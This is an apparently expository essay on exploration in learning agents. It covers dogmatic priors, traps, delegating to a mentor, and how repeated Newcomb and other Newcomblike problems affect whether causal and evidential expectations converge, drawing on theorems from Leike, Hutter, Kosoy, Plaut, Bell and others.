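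In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a huge opportunity.

### A prior that expects disaster

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a fear of this kind can make an agent stick to almost any policy. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no real computer could run. Roughly, AIXI gives some credence to every environment that a computer program could generate, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It gives more credence to environments with shorter programs, so its prior (its credences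 before it observes anything) depends on the programming language used to describe the environments.

Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the construction has four steps:

1. Choose any computable policy for the agent to obey, such as "always take the safe action", and a small number ε.
2. Start from an ordinary prior of AIXI's kind.
3. Define one more environment, which generates exactly the observations and rewards that the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent obeys. After the first disobedient action, it pays 0 forever.
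4. Mix the two, giving the punishing environment 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary prior.

With ε = 0.01, the agent begins about 99% sure that disobedience leads to permanent disaster. While it obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can shift credence from one to the other. It expects disobedience to earn 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise, which averages to less than 0.01. It therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01 per round.

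Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. It keeps following a policy that is right only a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time. In a bandit problem, the prior can keep the agent on any option with an expected reward above zero. In the prediction task, an agent that cares only about the current round would abandon this policy, because the threatened loss comes later.

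The agent still gives the truth some probability. At ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior gives every environment at least 1/200 of the weight it had in the ordinary prior. Demski can answer some worries about small credences by saying that a patient agent needs only a tiny p, but here p has to outweigh t, and patience doesn't change their ratio.

The construction needs a credence in the trap as high as 99% because the trap has to deter the agent whatever else the agent believes, even if the policy the agent is following yields very little reward. In the running example, 3% is enough because the safe action yields a high reward and the agent already doubts that the other action is better.

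Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a second version of the result that doesn't depend on adding a single peculiar environment. In it, every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent obeys but punishes any deviation forever, and the prior gives the twin far more weight than the original.

Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages behind such priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only languages that a short program can translate into some standard language and back, but this leaves open which language should be the standard. Their theorem shows that an agent can be patient, update correctly and rule out no computable environment, and still never explore, though it doesn't show that sensible agents have dogmatic priors.

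They note an exception for environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also looks further ahead as time passes, its expected reward approaches the best possible. Like Demski's conditions, these combine growing patience with the absence of traps.

### Why forced exploration is no cure

Forced exploration would show the agent when a fear is false, but it would also make the agent press Demski's world-destroying button. Exploring less often over time doesn't solve the problem. If the agent takes each untried action with probability 0.1/n in round n, the chance that it has pressed the button is about 53% after 1,000 rounds and 76% after a million, and it continues to rise towards 100%. With a probability of 0.1/n², the agent will probably never try either the button or a harmless action that would yield 8. The rule treats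 both actions the same, so any rate high enough to ensure that the agent tries the harmless one also ensures that it eventually presses the button.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger extends beyond random exploration. They consider agents that are "asymptotically optimal", which means that in any computable environment the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. Even an agent in an inescapable trap meets this weak requirement, because nobody could do better from there.

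Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for an agent that no longer has recognizable opportunities to bring about its own destruction. They chose that word because an ordinary person or autopilot always has such opportunities and would lose them only by losing most of their abilities.

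The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gave up some course of action after ten attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop at ten, or at any other number. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

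Some of these agents choose their experiments by how much information they expect to gain, rather than at random. Leike and Hutter say that one of them, BayesExp, has to take exploratory actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Demski's deliberate exploration takes that harm into account, but under his conjecture a patient agent still tries the action infinitely often while the disagreement lasts. If every try carried the same small risk of ruin, the agent would eventually be ruined, so the conjecture needs its exemption for traps.

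### Letting someone else go first

An agent that can learn only from its own actions has no general way to avoid traps while it learns. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per round and action b leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely test either action, and every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two. The agent therefore needs some knowledge from another source. Children get it from their parents, who, as Cohen and colleagues point out, let them risk a broken arm but not a broken neck.

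In any round, Kosoy's agent may let an adviser choose the action, and it then observes what the adviser does and what follows. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every situation it must take the best long-run action with at least some minimum probability.

Suppose that minimum is 10%, and the agent in the running example lets the adviser choose because its t is 0.04. If the adviser takes the doubtful action, the agent learns that it isn't a trap and sees what it yields. If the adviser keeps choosing the safe action, that is evidence that the doubtful action isn't better, because if it were, the adviser would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding it 44 times in a row. The agent can therefore learn to choose better than its adviser, who may take the best action only one time in ten.

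The algorithm works in stretches of several rounds. At the start of each stretch, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, it acts; otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It also discards hypotheses whose credence has become very small, which leaves a slight risk of error.

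Patience helps again when the agent can delegate to an adviser. Kosoy proves that the agent's average shortfall per round from the best possible reward is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999999 extends the agent's horizon from about 100 rounds to a million. The bound on the shortfall shrinks by a factor of ten, and the agent needs only about ten times as many delegations.

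The theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Its bound on the shortfall weakens quickly as hypotheses are added, becoming at least a thousand times weaker when there are a hundred times as many. The designer must also set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer to a mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that its probability of deferring falls to zero and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. In a simulated grid containing inescapable traps, Mentee deferred in about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than its mentor, which avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until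 they fell into a trap. The guarantee doesn't rule out disaster, because Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs, and the comparison with the mentor would then start from inside the trap.

### How often must the agent ask?

An agent that keeps meeting new situations may need a lot of help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. They first prove that in some problems, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would.

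The proof combines many small risks. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help an agent find it in another. A wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the groups, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

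Their positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Advice must also carry over to similar situations, so that following it in a new situation adds a risk no greater than a constant times the distance from the situation where the mentor gave it. Their algorithm runs a standard learning method but asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. As the number of rounds grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

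Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn high rewards, in worlds with infinitely many states. They compare the rewards of an agent and a mentor that start in the same state and then act separately, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor avoids, the comparison counts the full loss. The agent's average loss per round still falls to zero, because going wrong can lose it at most all its remaining reward, and its total extra chance of going wrong falls to zero.

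The number of questions depends on how many dimensions it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds grow as follows:

| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 algorithm | Questions, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent would still ask in most rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it must measure the similarity of situations perfectly. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also leave open how an agent could learn caution without a mentor. It might learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has had serious food poisoning may become more careful about food. Their model doesn't allow for this.

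### Advice about actions nobody takes

Kosoy's adviser and the mentors demonstrate actions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that a person could instead comment on the agent's expectations for actions it doesn't take. Nobody could review all of these expectations, but the person could concentrate on the ones that look badly wrong. Demski, crediting Kosoy, adds that this feedback can help with traps if the person has good information about them.

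In the running example, the supervisor wouldn't need to be very reliable. Suppose she always recognizes a harmless action but mistakes half of all traps for harmless ones. If she calls the doubtful action harmless, t falls from 0.04 to about 0.02. At a discount factor of 0.99, this raises the value of the trial from −6.8 to about 3.2. If the agent is patient enough, she could miss almost three quarters of all traps and her approval would still make the trial worthwhile.

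Demski offers this as a research direction and has no theorem for it. He thinks people are poor at putting numbers on rewards and worse at judging the value of everything that might follow from an action. Approving or disapproving of an action is easier for them, but it makes less use of the agent's own knowledge and planning. He also expects the approach to work only if nothing has corrupted the feedback.

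Advice has no effect on an agent with a dogmatic prior. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment produces everything the ordinary prior predicts, including whatever an adviser says, so the agent's credence in disaster does not change when the adviser calls the forbidden action harmless. Kosoy's agent avoids this problem because every hypothesis it considers includes an adviser who stays out of traps. Its designer gave it this trust in the adviser, and if that trust is misplaced, the agent cannot discover it.

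An agent that trusts the wrong adviser can do worse than it would with no adviser. In simulations without traps, *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares two kinds of expert, both of whom sometimes demonstrate the best action. When an expert's other demonstrations were random mistakes, the agent at worst gained nothing. When they were deliberately misleading and correct ones were rare, the agent ended up wrong about which world it was in and did worse than it would have without the expert.

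## When does trying the action fail to settle the disagreement?

An agent that is impatient or fears a trap may never try the action. Demski's argument also depends on the trial showing which expectation is right. It does in the running example, because the agent can soon tell an action that averages 8 from one that averages 3. In a repeated Newcomb problem, however, an agent can take the action round after round without getting evidence either way.

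### Two hypotheses about the boxes

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* works through this case. The small box again holds $1 and the large one holds $10 or nothing, but this time the predictor is never wrong. The agent faces the same problem in every round, and q is the probability it gives in the current round to taking only the large box (one-boxing) instead of both (two-boxing).

Demski compares two hypotheses about what each action would yield. On the physical hypothesis, the boxes' contents don't depend on the choice, so one-boxing would yield 10q and two-boxing 1 + 10q, as in the earlier causal calculation. On the logical hypothesis, the prediction depends on the choice, so one-boxing would yield 10 and two-boxing 1, which are also the agent's evidential expectations.

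| q | Physical: one-boxing | Physical: two-boxing | Logical: one-boxing | Logical: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The two hypotheses make different predictions only about the action the agent is sure it won't take. If it is sure it will two-box, both predict a payoff of 1, and if it is sure it will one-box, both predict 10.

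Suppose an agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis decides to one-box as an experiment. Once it has decided, q is close to 1, so both hypotheses predict $10, and it gets $10. The agent learns nothing from the trial, and it can foresee this, so the trial has no value of information. The agent has no other reason to one-box, because on the physical hypothesis two-boxing is always worth a dollar more. It therefore two-boxes in every round and receives $1, again as both hypotheses predict.

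### A belief that no payoff corrects

The two hypotheses make different predictions when the agent is unsure what it will do. At q = 0.5, the physical hypothesis predicts a payoff of 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, while the actual payoff is 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The logical hypothesis predicts the payoff correctly whichever action the agent takes, so such a round seems to count against the physical hypothesis.

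But under the physical hypothesis, one-boxing had a value of 5 only because the large box had an even chance of being full. If the agent one-boxes and finds $10, it learns that the box was full and concludes that two-boxing would have paid $11. If it two-boxes and finds only $1, it concludes that one-boxing would have paid nothing. It can't go back and make the other choice in that round, so after one-boxing it can go on believing forever that two-boxing would have paid $11.

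This is why, in a logical inductor, a trader who believes the logical hypothesis can be right about the action taken and still lose money on the action not taken. Suppose each action has a contract that pays whatever the action would yield, and the physical hypothesis dominates the market at q = 0.5. The trader buys the one-boxing contract at 5 and sells the two-boxing contract at 6. The action not taken has no observed result to determine a payout, so its contract is worth its new market price.

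| What the agent does | Profit on one-boxing contract | Profit on two-boxing contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 − 11 = −5 | 0 |
| Two-boxes | 0 − 5 = −5 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0 |

With equal stakes, the trader breaks even, since at these prices both contracts amount to bets on whether the large box is full. To profit, it would have to predict the agent's choice better than the market does. Breaking even doesn't increase its influence over prices, so they continue to follow the physical hypothesis.

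### Refunding the bets

As one repair, Demski proposes cancelling bets about actions the agent doesn't take. If the agent one-boxes, everyone who traded the two-boxing contract gets their money back. The trader in the example then makes 5 whichever action the agent takes. If the trader could repeat this often enough, its growing wealth would push the prices towards 10 and 1, and the agent would start to one-box.

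How often it can do so depends on how unsure the agent remains. With refunds, the trader gains 10 × (1 − q) when the agent one-boxes and 10q when it two-boxes. The average gain is 20q(1 − q), which is 5 at q = 0.5 but about 0.2 at q = 0.01. If q falls as 1/n², the trader's expected gains over all rounds are finite, as the bookmaker's were, and prices may never move far. Demski expects the agent would still need something like the chicken rule to keep it from becoming certain of its choice.

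Demski also hasn't worked out the contract in detail. The usual conditional bet combines a bet that the condition and the outcome both happen with a hedge against the condition failing. Its price responds to anything the agent can prove about the results of its actions, which Demski wants to avoid for separate reasons. He later sketched a contract that would not respond in this way, but granted that it "sounds like a huge hack".

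A commenter doubted that a repair was needed. Traders can disagree indefinitely about a contract that never pays out, and the commenter argued that the market price could then be anywhere between their valuations. After the agent one-boxes, the physical trader values the two-boxing contract at 11 and the logical trader at 1. If the price stayed at 6, neither would gain or lose on that contract, and the logical trader would keep the 5 it made on the other contract.

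Demski replied that a logical inductor sets each price where purchases and sales balance, so as long as the physical hypothesis holds most of the wealth, that price should move towards 11 once the agent has seen the $10. The commenter answered that the price could still not move if traders bought and sold nearly the same amounts over a wide range of prices, but conceded that adding traders who behave differently would disrupt this, and neither of them settled the question.

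### Should the record change the agent's mind?

Demski thinks it is irrational for an agent to keep believing that one-boxing earns less if, in its own experience, one-boxing consistently earns more on average. Suppose the agent has one-boxed a hundred times, for $10 each time, and two-boxed a hundred times, for $1 each time. On his view, it should eventually conclude from this record that one-boxing is better.

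Causal decision theorists have never disputed such records. On the physical hypothesis, the large box was full in the first hundred rounds and empty in the second hundred. The agent earned $1,100. With the same box contents, two-boxing in every round would have earned 100 × $11 + 100 × $1 = $1,200, and one-boxing in every round $1,000. The physical hypothesis predicts every payoff in the record as well as the logical one does, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change their relative probability.

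David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) discusses the one-boxer's taunt to the two-boxer. The standard causal reply is that one-boxers are richer because the predictor rewarded them in advance, and that anyone facing a full box would have gotten more by taking both. Lewis considered whether a predictor could instead reward choices that are irrational by evidential standards. He concluded that it could not, because convincing people that a choice brings a reward makes that choice rational by those standards.

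Others think causal theorists can use the same kind of argument. Schwarz points to a repeated betting problem in which causal theorists consistently do better than evidential theorists. He doesn't think either record settles the matter, since comparing results is fair only if everyone faces the same choice. If a host offers causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists rotten meat or stale bread, the causal theorists will eat better, but this doesn't make their theory right. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes success due to opportunities from success due to decisions. He argues that the usual taunt fails for this reason, and offers a new problem in which he thinks a similar argument succeeds against evidential decision theory.

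In the repeated problem, a single agent makes all the choices, but the causal reply still applies because the contents of the large box differ between rounds. Demski therefore can't rely on the record alone and also needs the principle that an action's expected payoff should match its average payoff when the agent takes it. He accepts elsewhere that no experiment can distinguish Newcomblike hypotheses of this kind, so the learning theorem he hopes to prove for causal agents would probably have to exclude Newcomblike problems.

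He argues that an agent without the principle may fail to learn much simpler things. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 should be able to find out which is better by trying both. But it might not learn even this if its beliefs about the option it passes up can stay unchanged however much experience it has.

### Payoffs that depend on why the agent acts

A colleague of Demski's defended the agent that keeps believing the physical hypothesis. This agent one-boxes only as an experiment, so it may suspect that the predictor pays $10 for experiments and would pay nothing if the agent one-boxed for the money. It can't test this suspicion, because one-boxing as a test is itself an experiment. Demski agrees that an agent with this suspicion can't learn, but he doubts that this justifies a learning rule that favors the physical hypothesis in ordinary Newcomb problems too.

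An environment can also penalize exploration itself. Suppose crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but whenever the agent crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent receives −10. A learner that initially believes crossing is good crosses for that reason and receives 10, which confirms its belief. A learner that initially believes crossing is bad crosses only to explore and receives −10, so more exploration would only strengthen its mistaken belief.

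LICDT and LIEDT, two simple agents built on logical inductors, show how exploration can affect what an agent learns. Both explore in a small fraction of rounds, at times the inductor can't foresee, and take whichever action they least expect to take when exploring. In all other rounds they choose the action with the highest expected payoff, which they calculate differently:

- LIEDT, the evidential version, uses E(U | a), the expected payoff given that it takes action a.
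- LICDT, the causal version, uses E(U | a, exploring), the expected payoff given that it takes action a while exploring.

LICDT treats exploration as a randomized trial. If it takes an action at random, the action shouldn't be evidence of anything it doesn't cause.

LIEDT and LICDT don't always behave as their names suggest. The first theorem concerns LIEDT in a Newcomb problem where the predictor knows the agent's probability q of one-boxing but not which action it will take. The payoff is 10q, minus 1 if the agent one-boxes. Since LIEDT also knows q, it learns nothing more about the large box from its own action. It comes to expect 10q − 1 from one-boxing and 10q from two-boxing, so it converges to two-boxing except when it explores. If the predictor knew the action itself, one-boxing would yield 9 and two-boxing 0, and both LIEDT and LICDT would one-box.

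The second theorem concerns blackmail. A disaster that costs the agent 2 happens in 1% of rounds. A researcher who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter asking for 1, but only if exactly one of these is true: the disaster is happening, or the agent will pay. In rounds where LICDT gets a letter and explores, it loses 1 if it pays, because there is never a disaster in those rounds, and 2 if it refuses, because there always is. It therefore converges to paying, although paying doesn't prevent the disaster. An agent that always refuses loses an average of 0.02 per round. An agent that always pays gets a letter in the 99% of rounds without a disaster, so it loses an average of 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01.

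LICDT's trials don't protect it here because the researcher foresees exploratory actions as well as ordinary ones. The details of the exploration rule can also change the result. Suppose disasters are much rarer than 1% and the rule makes the agent refuse whenever it is more than 99% sure that it will pay. If it usually paid, almost every letter would be a sign that it was about to pay, so its confidence would pass 99% and the rule would make it refuse. It therefore ends up refusing most of the time and saves money, but only because its confidence that it will pay keeps triggering the rule.

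A fairness condition excludes the troll's bridge. A decision problem is fair if any two agents with the same long-run action probabilities can expect the same long-run payoff from each action, and if that payoff is the same whether or not the agent is exploring. One conjecture is that LICDT and LIEDT can settle on the same behavior in a narrower class of problems, where payoffs depend only on the action and the agent's own probabilities, and vary smoothly with those probabilities. The only proof so far covers the simple case where payoffs depend on the action alone and no two actions have the same payoff.

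### A casino that exploits inclinations

An agent's reasons can also matter because something it hasn't noticed influences both its choice and its payoff. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Sober gamblers are drawn to machine 1 when the lights are off and to machine 2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the reverse. The casino knows this and sets the chances of winning accordingly. The asterisks mark the machine that each gambler is inclined to play:

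| | Sober, lights off | Sober, lights blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, lights blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers win 15% of the time on either machine when they follow their inclinations, and 30% of the time when an inspector assigns them to machines at random. For a gambler unaware of the hidden factors, the evidential expectation of each machine is therefore 0.15 and the counterfactual expectation is 0.30.

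A randomized trial confirms the 0.30 but does not reveal the best strategy, which is to play the machine one is not drawn to. Someone drawn to machine 1 wins on machine 2 with probability 0.50 if sober and 0.40 if drunk, for an average of 0.45, and the same is true of someone drawn to machine 2 who plays machine 1. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing at random because they compare only the machines' overall averages, which are equal. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, their losses relative to the best strategy grow in proportion to the number of plays.

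Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also simulated 1,000 plays with three versions of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. The standard version won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew the hidden factors. A version that took its initial inclination into account won 11 fewer times. A third version also used records of how often gamblers won by following their inclinations, and it won only 1 fewer time.

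In a second casino, gamblers who follow their inclinations win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but in a randomized trial the figures are 35% and 37.5%. A gambler could therefore pick machine 1 based on the first figures and machine 2 based on the trial. Always playing machine 2 is still worse than going against one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

Once a gambler notices that she is drawn to machine 1, her final choice provides no further evidence about whether she is drunk or the lights are blinking. Her causal and evidential expectations then agree, at 0.15 for machine 1 and 0.45 for machine 2. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in bandit problems the best strategy that uses the agent's inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it. But noticing an inclination doesn't make the two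 expectations agree in Demski's Newcomb problem, because the predictor foresees the final choice even when it goes against the inclination.

### Learners whose policy affects the payoff

A trial can also mislead because it measures an action under one policy, while the agent then follows another. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way every day. The trial might show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But once self-driving cars are common and known to be always careful, people may cut them off more often. Journeys then take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

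In the problems Bell and colleagues study, payoffs depend on both the agent's action and its policy, the probability with which it chooses each action. In their Newcomb problem, the small box holds $5 and the large box holds $10 with probability q, the agent's actual probability of one-boxing.

| q | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.90 | 14.90 | 9.95 |
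| 0.5 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 7.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 5.05 |

The agent's average payoff is 5 + 5q, so the best policy is to always one-box. But a learner that nearly always one-boxes, and estimates each action's value from its payoffs, will find that two-boxing pays $5 more on the rare occasions it tries it. It then starts to two-box more often, q falls, and both actions pay less.

Bell and colleagues prove that some learners can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, under which no other action would pay more than the ones the learner takes. The result covers learners that come to choose the action they rate highest and whose ratings become accurate if their policy settles. Ordinary learning methods meet the second condition if they keep trying every action. In this Newcomb problem, such a learner can settle only on always two-boxing, for $5 a round. A learner that stops exploring can also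 settle on one-boxing, for $10 a round, because it no longer sees how much two-boxing would pay. The endless exploration that is supposed to close the gap in Demski's argument can therefore halve this learner's income.

In this version the physical hypothesis is correct. The predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, so an agent that usually one-boxes can occasionally two-box and collect from both boxes. Demski's predictor foresees the action itself, so his agent never gets the $11 it believes it could get. Bell and colleagues point out that if a predictor foresees the action with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one where each action has its own average payoff. If those averages are the earlier $9 for one-boxing and $2 for two-boxing, a learner that tried both often enough would one-box.

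Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a learner that nearly always stays in the city will usually find Death there, and its few attempts to flee will usually succeed. It therefore switches to fleeing, Death's prediction changes, and staying looks better again. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even learners that mix their actions more gradually almost surely never converge.

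A learner can avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to whole policies instead of single actions. It would then compare $10 a round for always one-boxing with $5 for always two-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier work, such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expectation.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies and tested it on Newcomb's problem with boxes of $1 and $10. If the predictor has accuracy α, always one-boxing earns 10α and always two-boxing earns 1 + 10(1 − α), so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy both above and below that threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn from a trial.

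## How much of the argument has been proved?

Demski conjectured that the two expectations converge, provided his ideas about learning work out. He wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he had no detailed theory yet. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation, but several theorems cover parts of the argument.

### What a theorem would have to assume

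The agent Demski has in mind may hold almost any counterfactual beliefs that match what happens when it acts, and all its exploration is deliberate. He hoped to prove that such an agent learns if it knows that no action is catastrophic. Better still would be a proof that it explores everything except what it considers too risky. The conditions he thought a proof would need support different steps of the argument:

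| Assumption | Step that depends on it |
|---|---|
| The discount factor is close to 1 | Later gains repay the cost of a trial |
| There are no traps | A failed trial costs only a limited amount |
| The agent gets good feedback about payoffs | Taking the action shows the agent what it yields |
| The problem is not Newcomblike | The result favors one expectation over the other |
| The agent considers the true hypothesis, or has a substitute for it | If the evidential number is right, the agent gives that possibility enough credence to test it |

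Demski describes a weak and a strong version of the no-traps condition. In the weak version, the environment has no traps and the agent is almost certain of this from the start. The strong version assumes nothing about the agent's initial beliefs. The theorem would have to show that a patient agent explores enough whenever it believes that exploring is safe, so that only a fear of traps could stop it from learning. This could hold only in the limit of extreme patience, because the results on incomplete learning show that a run of bad luck can also make an agent stop exploring.

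The simplest assumption about feedback is that the agent observes a payoff every round. Demski would also like to cover feedback that only gradually reveals how well the agent is doing.

The condition about Newcomblike problems also has two versions. The weak one is that the agent is very confident that its problem isn't Newcomblike. Demski defines a Newcomblike problem as one in which the two expectations differ, so this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the choice isn't Newcomblike, and that if it isn't, both expectations for the doubtful action are 3. If the agent gives the action a probability of 0.1, learning that it takes the action can raise its credence in the Newcomblike hypotheses from 0.01 to at most 0.1. With payoffs no higher than 10, its evidential expectation is then at most 3.7. A large gap is possible only if the action's probability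 is close to 0.01 or lower, so the theorem would be needed only for rare actions.

The strong version requires no assumption about Newcomblike problems, but it also guarantees less. The agent would discard every hypothesis that experiments can refute and choose among the rest by how plausible it finds them. In the repeated Newcomb problem, it could keep believing the physical hypothesis forever.

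The last condition is needed because a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all wrong may keep switching between them. Demski suspects that a logical inductor doesn't need a fully correct hypothesis. A trader that can predict only that the doubtful action averages more than 5 can profit from doing so, and market prices will come to reflect that prediction even if no trader can predict anything else. He therefore suggests assuming only that some trader can track the environment well enough.

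He sketches how this might work in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict the agent's decisions but not the output of a random device. Suppose a trader bets that, in the long run, no option will do better than letting the device pick each move with equal probability. If the trader is right, the agent learns to use the device, and if not, the agent has found something better. Either way, it does at least as well as it would by always using the device.

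### A theorem for patient Bayesians

A theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* comes closest to proving the exploration step. It concerns regret, the amount by which an agent's payoff falls short of the best possible in its environment. A set of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing actions makes the average regret per round approach zero under every hypothesis in the set as the discount factor approaches 1. Any set of bandit problems is learnable, but a set is not learnable if it contains two hypotheses that disagree about which of two actions is a trap, as in Kosoy's example.

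Suppose a learnable set is finite or can be put in a numbered list, and an agent gives every hypothesis in it credence above zero. By the theorem, if the agent simply maximizes its expected discounted payoff, so that all its exploration is deliberate, its regret also approaches zero under every hypothesis.

The theorem can be proved from the agent's expected regret, which is the average of its regret under each hypothesis, weighted by credence. Because the set is learnable, some policy has an expected regret close to zero when the discount factor is close to 1. The agent's own policy has the lowest expected regret of any policy, so its expected regret is also close to zero. If its credence in a hypothesis is 0.05, the expected regret includes 0.05 times the regret under that hypothesis. Regret is never negative, so this term can't exceed the total, and the regret under that hypothesis is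 at most 20 times the expected regret.

In the running example, suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.05 to the doubtful action averaging 8 instead of 3:

| Discount factor | Expected regret per round | Upper limit on regret if the action averages 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.0019 | 0.038 |

If the action does average 8, an agent that never tries it has a regret of 3 per round. The limit allows that much regret at 0.9, where the agent never tries the action, but not at 0.99.

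For Bayesian agents, value of information is enough to produce the exploration Demski wants, under assumptions much like his. But the theorem is about payoffs, not the gap between the two expectations, and it allows gaps that don't affect the agent's choices to last forever.

The agent must also give the true hypothesis a credence above zero. Fudenberg and He's agent, which never tries the better option however patient it is, gives the exact truth zero credence because it spreads its doubts over a continuum of hypotheses.

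*Performance guarantees* gives another example of what can happen when an agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment. The agent chooses between two actions, one of which gives less reward, and neither affects what it observes. Its observations spell out a Morse code message that a long run of rewards will follow if it takes the less rewarding action until a certain round. When the rewards don't arrive, it receives a new message that they will come later. With a suitably chosen prior, the agent obeys for a fixed share of its expected lifetime, so greater patience doesn't remove the loss. The agent's hypotheses contain no traps, but they also don't include an environment where such messages are repeatedly false.

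### Exploration as a requirement

These Bayesian agents immediately work out every consequence of their beliefs, which no real agent can do. Oesterheld and colleagues instead consider agents with limited computing power. They require that the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. They also require that if a hypothesis predicts higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent keep rejecting it only if tests show that its predictions are too high.

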